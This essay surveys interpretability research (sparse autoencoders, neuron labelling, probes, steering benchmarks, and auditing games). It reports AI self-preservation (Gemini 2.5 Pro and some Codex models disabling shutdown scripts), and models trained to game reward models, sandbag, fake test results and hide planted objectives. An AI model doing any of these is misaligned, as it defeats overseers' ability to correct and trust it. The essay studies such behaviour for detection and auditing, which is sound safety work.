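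Other groups have applied the method to small models. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* trained transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with 49,152 features per layer and 589,824 in all, or 16 for every neuron in the model's perceptrons. Replacing the perceptrons with transcoders breaks the computation into simpler pieces but gives researchers many more of them to label.

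### Why 97.5% can be a poor score

Sparse autoencoders allow a broader measure than circuits do. Researchers can make a model continue its work from the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations, and see how much worse it becomes at predicting ordinary text. They measure this by the model's loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A common way to report the result is

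loss recovered = (ablated loss − reconstructed loss) / (ablated loss − original loss).

The original loss is the intact model's loss, the reconstructed loss is its loss with the autoencoder in place, and the ablated loss is its loss when researchers remove the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than removing the activations scores 0%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 10. The loss recovered is then (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2.0) = 97.5%. This score is high partly because the ablated model predicts so badly. A loss of 10 means giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which is not much better than guessing at random from the vocabulary. With a gentler ablation that raised the loss only to 4, the same autoencoder would have scored 90%.

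It is more informative to ask how much less training would have produced a model with the same loss. Suppose loss falls in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05, an exponent close to one that OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020. An increase from 2.0 to 2.2 is a factor of 1.1, and because 1 / 0.05 = 20, it corresponds to 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times less compute. Small losses of quality quickly become large losses of compute:

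| Reconstructed loss | Loss recovered | Increase in loss | Equivalent reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 99.75% | 1% | 1.2 times |
| 2.1 | 98.75% | 5% | 2.7 times |
| 2.2 | 97.5% | 10% | 6.7 times |
| 2.4 | 95% | 20% | 38 times |

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. With the exponent above, that is about a 12% increase in loss. OpenAI said that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

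The autoencoder covered a single layer, and replacing the activations at every layer would presumably have done more damage. The measure can also overstate how much has been explained, because an autoencoder could score 100% even if its features meant nothing to people. Still, a model that has lost nine tenths of the benefit of its training compute is far from useless, and the features that survive may include the ones a researcher cares about. The loss cannot show whether they do, because it depends mostly on common text.

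### A second look at neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Cammarata now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. His estimate for Qwen3-32B suggests that neurons in large models are fairly tidy. He argues this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published on 15 October 2026 and revised two weeks later.

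Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. In 2020, he and others described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It became a standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata now believes the neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that rounded shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. "V shapes" is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it also predicts which images should leave the neuron inactive.

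He argues that most of the remaining mixture comes from what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it begins to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", some Bengali text and web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of ordinary characters. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

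In 2023, at OpenAI, Cammarata and his colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and then use the descriptions to predict when the neurons would be active. With that method he interpreted only 1.7% of them, Hindustan Times reports. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and has promised details in a companion paper.

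Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and only the 90% figure is for poles. If 10% of poles fail the test, up to 20% of neurons could have a pole that fails, and a neuron whose poles each have one job may still have two jobs. Even within a single model, the rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects both better explanations and a different standard. The sample is large enough to keep the margin of error from chance to about four percentage points, but the definition of "one main meaning" is a much bigger source of uncertainty. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a summary of other coverage, notes that the Qwen3 figures depend on the thresholds chosen.

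*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, unintentionally shows the danger of trusting a plausible explanation. It imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and explains that Italy produces them all. This might be a real insight into how a model groups things. But a person who looks long enough can find a link between almost any five objects, and language models are good at this too. The explanation deserves belief only if it predicts how the neuron will respond to things that were not on the list, such as Parmesan and German sports cars.

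### Whether superposition is wrong

If Cammarata is right, developers may be able to use the parts list they already have, which would remove one of the main reasons for training autoencoders. He also says that researchers misread the evidence that made superposition the leading explanation for mixed neurons. On his account, superposition puts unrelated concepts together because they rarely occur together, whereas generalization groups similar concepts because the network treats them alike.

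Neurons that respond to several features do not by themselves show that a model uses superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways that neurons can be mixed without it. In the simplest, a layer with two neurons represents two features along diagonal directions, so both neurons respond to both features even though there are as many neurons as features.

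Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, but this trend would not settle which theory is right either. A believer in superposition could also expect it, since a network with more neurons has less need to share them. A better test would vary only the crowding. Earlier tests of superposition mostly used toy models in which the experimenters had defined the features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test, which trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 that had learned sparse features from ordinary text. The small layer reproduced the large one's output with a normalised error of 0.078. A layer can therefore reproduce most of the output of one eight times as wide, as superposition requires. This does not show that large language models compress their features in the same way without being trained to imitate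 a wider layer.

Both accounts may be partly right. Researchers who probed language models in 2023 found that early layers represent many features with combinations of neurons, while some middle-layer neurons seemed to be dedicated to a single kind of context. Before Cammarata's essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) published evidence that supports him in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that the neurons in a model's perceptrons are as sparse a basis as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and they developed a way to trace circuits directly through the neurons. Researchers may therefore be able to do without a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, for some purposes, even if superposition is common.

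### From labelled neurons to working explanations

Nanda told reporters that the essay was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him. He also objects that even if every label were correct, it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks.

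Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 perceptron neurons, which form about 328 million possible pairs. Most of those pairs surely do nothing special together, but someone who has labelled every neuron still has to find the pairs that do. The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. With 64 layers and two poles per neuron, 2–4% of the poles is between about 65,000 and 130,000.

Cammarata answers that each piece researchers identify limits what its neighbours can be, as in a jigsaw puzzle, so the work should get easier as they identify more. He thinks it may be easier to understand the whole network than to extract one vague concept, such as deception, from a mass of unexplained neurons. He also no longer regards neurons mainly as detectors, and in a passage that *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes, he suggests asking "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". This is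 the right question for a manual, since it concerns what a part does, but the 90% figure covers neurons only one at a time. He calls it highly speculative that this approach might be most of what the field needs.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring what neurons do. The researchers searched Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, for small groups of neurons that support the same computation, without specifying the computation in advance. They tested whether each group was necessary and sufficient for the model's behaviour on a prompt. They found thousands of groups, for tasks including grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On prompts they had not used in the search, groups of at most 128 neurons passed both tests in at least one layer 10.3% of the time.

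A group of 128 is less than 1% of the neurons in one of the model's layers, so it is encouraging that such groups are sometimes enough. But they passed on only about a tenth of the prompts, and a group that passes in one layer explains only one stage of the computation. This is consistent with Cammarata's estimate, because each neuron could have a clear function even if a typical prompt required thousands of them. In that case, the list of what each neuron does would be nearly complete, but descriptions of how the neurons work together would still be long.

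Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Cammarata's audits. His employer sells interpretability, which is another reason to wait for one. If other researchers confirm his figures using explanations that predict activity on new text, there will be much better evidence that most parts of a large model can be named. So far, his work has done more to shift the argument over neurons than to show how much of any model's behaviour people can explain.

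### A workspace inside Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked instead for the part of Claude's activity that the model can report and use in reasoning. They compared it to the "global workspace" of a psychological theory in which separate brain processes send important information to a central system, where other processes can use it and the person can put it into words. The comparison concerns only how the information is used, and does not imply that Claude has experiences.

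To find the workspace, the researchers used a method called the Jacobian lens. For a word such as "France", it measures how a tiny change to each number in the model's activations would affect the score for saying "France" later on. In simplified form, the direction for the word is

v(France) = the average over many prompts of ∂(score for "France") / ∂h,

where h is the list of activations at a chosen layer. The average is essential. In a British account of the Napoleonic Wars, the concept "enemy" might push the model towards saying "France", but over about a thousand varied prompts such accidents should cancel out.

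Swapping France for China, which changed Claude's answer about a currency, was one of several tests of these directions. When the researchers asked Claude what it was thinking about, it named concepts whose directions were active. When they inserted a concept, Claude named that one. Asking Claude to think about a topic without mentioning it also activated the topic's direction. These results, which cover several kinds of task, are good evidence that the directions carry information the model uses.

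However, the workspace plays no part in most of what Claude does, so a full account of it would leave out most of the computation. The lens is also likely to miss concepts that have no convenient word, because each direction belongs to a word the model could say. The workspace may still be particularly valuable for safety, because a plan that takes several steps of unwritten reasoning would probably have to pass through it. But a harmful habit that worked as automatically as recalling a capital city might never appear there.

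## Does looking inside beat simpler methods?

An incomplete manual is useful if people do better with it than without it. Without one, they can still reword a language model's prompt, train the model a little further, or have another model check its answers. Until 2025, researchers seldom tested their more elaborate interpretability techniques against these alternatives on the same task. When they began to, sparse autoencoders did badly, and the results helped persuade Google DeepMind's team to give up on reverse-engineering whole models.

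Sceptics had raised the issue earlier. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability might make AI safer and argued that nearly all were either out of reach or easier to achieve by other means. The sceptic in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* made a similar complaint the same year. At the time, neither side had many direct comparisons to cite.

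### Harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of linear probes with classifiers built from a handful of interpretable autoencoder features. The task was to tell from the activations of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B whether a user's request was harmful. A linear probe can learn anything that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, including accidental patterns from how people collected them. The researchers had expected the autoencoder classifiers to be less able to learn such patterns, and so to cope better with unfamiliar requests.

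The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests inside jailbreaks, such as an instruction to act out the request as a character in a show. Others looked harmful but only asked the model to count the words in a dangerous text. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. Classifiers that combined about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder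 further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations rather than the original activations, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A drop of 0.048 is roughly the difference between one wrong ranking in 1,000 and one in 20.

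The researchers could not tell how much of the result was due to flaws in the autoencoders. Harmful intent may be a fuzzy category that the model does not build from a few simple concepts, in which case no small combination of features would capture it, even from a perfect list. The autoencoders may also have missed the right features. The researchers still saw the result as evidence against autoencoders as a practical tool, because a linear probe had found a direction that worked.

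The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of training prompts responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the final comparison. This made the linear probe more robust too, so the scores understate the autoencoder's contribution.

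### A hundred other tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried a much wider range of tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Peng, Movva and colleagues count 113 tasks in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations and another on the features that an autoencoder extracted from them. They repeated the comparison with few examples, very uneven classes or wrong labels, because interpretable features might help most when the data are poor. The autoencoder classifiers did not perform better overall under any of these conditions.

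Autoencoders did occasionally win on individual datasets, so adding them to simple methods might still help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests this too, but reports no combination of autoencoders and simple methods that consistently beat a combination of simple methods alone. Simple methods also matched autoencoders at exposing misleading clues in a dataset, the one task where Google DeepMind's autoencoder had helped. A researcher can find much the same clues by reading the texts on which a linear probe is most active.

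*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative" than the ones the researchers had posted a few months before. They describe repeatedly being misled by promising results for autoencoders that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Their conclusion is more credible because they had wanted autoencoders to win. Their experience is also a reason to be cautious about successes that nobody has tested against a strong baseline.

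In one such success, Anthropic researchers found that autoencoders were slightly better than linear probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder classifier combining evidence from different parts of a prompt. A probe can also do this if it works like an attention head and learns which words to give more weight. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, autoencoders did not consistently beat probes of this kind.

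### Steering towards a concept

Researchers also hoped that features would let them control a model. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared 15 methods of detecting concepts, steering a model towards them, or both. They used 500 concepts and the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Potts, a co-author, defended the field against its sceptics later that year.

The comparison gave autoencoders a head start, because the 500 concepts came from the labels of existing autoencoder features. Most of the other methods had to learn each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it. A language model produced these for less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent per concept. The simplest method, difference in means, uses the direction

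w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it).

It detects the concept by measuring how far a model's activations point along w, and steers by adding a multiple of w to them.

In the steering test, a model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to work a concept into the answer, for example the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these marks,

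score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is 0 if any of them is 0. A fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the bridge scores nothing, and neither does gibberish about the bridge.

These are the averages over both models for the methods that matter most here:

| Method | What it works with | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text | 0.929 | 0.894 |
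| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both jobs | Activations | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | Activations | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using the examples | Activations | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
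| Counting words | Text | 0.914 | – |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the autoencoders at steering. In concept-by-concept comparisons, its win rate against them was 94.5%, counting ties as half a win.

Much of the autoencoders' deficit in detection came from poor labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used labelled examples to find the feature that best matched each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to a respectable 0.917, but steering did not improve. A classifier that only counts words did almost as well at detection. The improvement also required labelled examples, and one of the main attractions of an autoencoder is that it doesn't need them.

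Linear probes were nearly the best method for detection but among the worst for steering. A direction that separates two kinds of text isn't necessarily one the model uses, as Trott's warning about probes implies.

Among the methods that steer along a single direction, ReFT-r1 came closest to prompting. In the smaller model, it scored 0.633 at the earlier of two layers, against 0.698 for prompting. In the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored at most 0.630. If prompting keeps improving with scale, its lead will be even greater in today's far larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

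### Better labels

In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated autoencoders. They replaced the machine-written feature labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature matched a tag if it was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag, but rarely on as large a share in other posts. They kept the best matches, up to 50, and ran AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B.

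With topics from several of the forums, steering scored roughly as well as LoRA did in AxBench, about 0.6 for this model. That is around three times the autoencoders' previous score, but still below prompting.

The improvement is real, but the comparison with LoRA is inexact because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on theirs. Their topics may have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also began with features that had a clear match, whereas a person who wants to steer a model usually begins with a concept, and the autoencoder may not have a feature for it.

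Their result bears more on understanding models than on controlling them. One of their filters favoured features with a direct effect on the model's output, and dropping it made little difference. Features they chose only for matching a topic in existing text usually pushed the model's own writing towards that topic too, which is good evidence that the labels were right. Jørgensen and Hansen are almost as sceptical about practical uses as Wu and colleagues. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and doubt that it is much use in a product.

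Experiments with random directions by Korznikov and colleagues, also from 2026, add to the doubt, because autoencoders that had learned much less than usual did nearly as well on some of the same kinds of task. So the 2026 results have narrowed the gap in steering under favourable conditions, but the methods still rank in the same order.

### Probes look inside too

None of this shows that looking inside a model is useless. Google DeepMind's test compared two ways of looking inside, and the simpler one, a linear probe that reads the model's activations, did better. It recognised harmful requests almost perfectly. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well it did, and they expect that companies could already use probes to monitor frontier models cheaply.

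But the same test cannot show that reading activations works better than reading text, because both kinds of classifier used activations. AxBench did include methods that read only text. In detection, difference in means scored only slightly higher (0.942) than a language model that read the passage and judged it (0.929). The stronger argument for probes is that they need less computation. A probe needs a few thousand multiplications per token, using activations that the model has to compute anyway, while a second language model may need billions. Probes may also have an advantage when the text contains no sign of what they are meant to detect, as when a model conceals what it is doing, but these tests did not cover such cases.

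A probe is also a poor example of a page from a manual, because a developer can use it to detect harmful requests without learning how the model recognises harm or what it does next. The success of probes is therefore evidence that access to a model's internals is useful in practice, but much weaker evidence that explanations of those internals are useful.

### Concepts nobody asked for

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think people have drawn the wrong lesson from them. In probing and steering, researchers choose the concept in advance, and many methods work well for concepts they can already name. An autoencoder instead produces a long list of concepts without being told what to look for, and people can search the list for the ones that answer their question. These concepts can be familiar ones. A newspaper editor knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts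 how many people click on a headline.

They also explain why autoencoders should be expected to do worse than simpler methods at detection. An autoencoder works from a model's activations, so its features cannot contain information that the activations lack, and an imperfect reconstruction contains less. Autoencoders could still help a classifier that has few examples by removing irrelevant information, as Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped they would.

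The best evidence for the claim about discovery comes from a 2025 study by Movva and others, which did include baselines. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how much readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe each one. This gave them hypotheses of the form "headlines that mention X get more engagement". Their method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, using topic models, or following the same procedure without an autoencoder, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is also one of the two lead authors of the position paper, so confirmation from people with less at stake would be useful.

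Others have used the same approach to compare models and inspect data, and have found patterns that few researchers would have thought to test for. One team found that the larger of two OLMo models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Another studied the human judgements that developers use to train models, and found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that stressed environmental sustainability.

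The attribution graphs for Claude also belong in this category. When the model adds 36 and 59, one feature represents a sum of roughly 40 and roughly 50, another represents a final digit of 5, and together they produce 95. Peng and colleagues point out that such computations are hard to guess in advance. But they don't cite a comparison with a simpler method for this case, although they do for the headlines.

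Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery. If a feature misses half the headlines it should respond to, a detector built on it will fail, but a hypothesis based on it can still hold up because researchers can put the concept into words and check it against the headlines without the autoencoder.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts does not fit all the evidence. Finding a misleading clue in a dataset is a discovery, but Kantamneni and colleagues could do it about as well with simple methods. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some people will consider acting on known concepts the more important problem. For safety, though, developers have particular reason to worry about flaws nobody has thought of, so even a modest advantage in finding them could be valuable.

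### Google DeepMind changes course

Smith and colleagues published their results in March 2025 and announced that their team would give autoencoders lower priority. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team abandoned complete reverse engineering as its main goal and called on others to do the same.

One reason was the team's disappointment with the progress of such work, including its own. Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away, and models compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Current models also work through long chains of steps, use tools, and choose their words partly at random, so there is far more computation to explain than in GPT-2. A more hopeful reason was that models have begun to do things worth explaining for safety, such as noticing that they are being tested, and researchers have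 made useful progress on some of these without understanding most of the model. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it considers AGI within two to five years likely enough that it especially values results in that period.

The post recommends that researchers choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, and then a proxy task they can measure on today's models. If the North Star is to find hidden goals in future systems, the proxy task might be to find a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a current model. Another project aimed to control what a model learns when every training example contains a misleading clue. Its proxy task was to stop a model from learning such a clue without changing the data, which the researchers did by removing unwanted concepts from the activations during training.

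Success on a good proxy task would convince people that they had moved closer to the North Star. The team criticizes its own record by this standard. It spent much of 2024 trying to improve how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, but never worked out what a given reduction in error would allow anyone to do. Its one test on harmful requests was more informative. The team also warns that researchers can become too attached to a proxy. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a strategic liar.

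The team's rule is to start with the simplest methods, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop something new only when these have failed. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had learned that it would soon be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers found confusion in its written reasoning about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

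This is a persuasive case for trying simple methods first, but it depended on the model writing down the relevant part of its reasoning. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same fix. When the team does recommend looking inside, it again favours simple tools. In the safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, autoencoders did not outperform a steering direction from a single pair of prompts.

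The team's new programme covers anything that uses a model's internals or aims to explain its behaviour, such as reading its written reasoning. The team does not claim that all of this is mechanistic interpretability. This is a sensible way to run a safety team, but it makes the team's record harder to use in the dispute, because a critic of mechanistic interpretability could accept every success in the Gemini study and regard it as evidence for their own side.

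### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who had led the work on GPT-4's autoencoder at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few of a program's values at a time, which can take many experiments and leave a misleading picture. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs and discover several wrong assumptions at once. He expects full understanding to matter most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they may if a model is scheming.

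Gao's other main argument is that future systems may be very different from today's, and developers who do not know why a safety technique works cannot tell when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic techniques will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

He also denies that ambitious research lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values that its written explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs as well. They can test a circuit by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. The strictest measures that Gao and others can devise give every existing technique "a score of precisely zero", which sceptics can cite as evidence of how far the field has to go. Researchers therefore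 have to use weaker measures and gradually make them stricter.

Gao's main evidence of progress is OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models. Researchers train these small language models from scratch with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections to trace. Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small with 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. According to Gao, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity in a weight-sparse model, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

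OpenAI's researchers also tested these circuits somewhat more strictly than Wang and colleagues had tested theirs. They replaced activations outside the circuit with averages over the full range of the model's training text, not just over similar sentences. The circuits still worked, but the test is weaker than full causal scrubbing, and neurons picked at random from the models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

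A weight-sparse model is closer to Krueger's car than to his elephant, because its developers make it understandable from the start, so his question about competitiveness applies to it. Gao accepts that the approach cannot scale to frontier models. He hopes it could produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and that researchers would learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He also suggests connecting a sparse model to an existing one to explain a narrow part of the existing model's behavior. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for frontier use.

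A commenter on Gao's post asked what full understanding would mean, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter saw little reason to distinguish that aim from pragmatic interpretability. Another reader defended the distinction, arguing that a simple signal loses its value as developers train against it, whereas someone who understood the cause of a problem might be able to correct it directly. That would be a real advantage, but it remains a prediction because nobody has such methods yet.

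### Choosing discoveries by their use

The most fundamental objection to the pragmatic approach is that people cannot find major discoveries by choosing research for its expected use. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before developing their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years. On this view, asking about impact at every step discourages the open-ended curiosity that produces breakthroughs.

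The team had anticipated a version of this objection and said it might be true. It wants some researchers to continue undirected work, though its members disagree about how many. But it believes that curiosity already draws more people to such work than the results justify, and that the hard part is telling which difficult ideas deserve persistence. People remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, but nobody has counted the equally curious people whose ideas led nowhere. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which the post praises, explores much more freely and uses objective tasks mainly to check what it has found. The post attributes part of that team's success to early access to new models, where there is more left to discover.

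Newton's example also fits the pragmatic rules better than it first appears. The team accepts a surprising prediction as a proxy task, even one with no obvious bearing on safety, and Newton could account for the known orbits of the planets when he published his theory. He might have broken the rule about time, since the team suggests reviewing exploratory work after about two weeks. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return, but the comet did not reappear until 1758, 71 years after Newton published the theory.

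## What audits of models have found

In an audit, investigators examine one model for dangerous or unwanted tendencies. Some audits are games in which investigators look for a flaw that colleagues have planted. In others, developers assess real models before releasing them. Evidence from a model's internals is most valuable when it reveals something behavioural tests missed. It adds less when it confirms what testers already suspected, though it can help if the behaviour was ambiguous.

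### A model trained to please its graders

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from documents claiming that reward models make certain errors, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded it for exploiting some of these errors and trained it to conceal this. It also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

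Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed.

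This suggests that more access helps, but not that interpretability made the difference. A team that searches the training data and finds documents about errors in reward models has a strong clue before it examines any activations. Four teams is also a very small sample. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

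Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran a later game with models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify these models. That result alone does not show that access to the models' internals would have been enough.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

People cannot play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the game thousands of times and change one tool at a time.

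The researchers started with Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours to plant in it. One version of the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The method that explicitly penalised confessions worked better. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

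The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. These are some of the average success rates over all 56 models:

| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
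| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all make the model produce text outside its usual role. One, text completion, has it continue a passage that is not formatted as a chat. The others have it write what the user might say next, or continue an answer whose first words the investigator has chosen. These tools did no better than ordinary chat when the investigator used them without help, but they worked when a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the results.

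No tool that used internals did as well as these three. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same training against confession. When that training was stronger, the investigator did between three and four percentage points worse with the internal tools. The hardest models were those trained on conversations and given the stronger training, on which no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

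Internal tools sometimes revealed what chatting had missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which found features for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools. None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. When the investigator made that model write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator usually guessed the behaviour from that.

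The investigator caused some of the failures. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty was misleading, because it often made them admit to misconduct they had not been trained to commit.

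The comparison may also have put the internal tools at a disadvantage. The autoencoder and the activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, whereas the investigator could give the helper model a hint about what to try. A bias that appears only in conversations with Anthropic's staff may leave little trace in the activations from generic prompts. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same clues.

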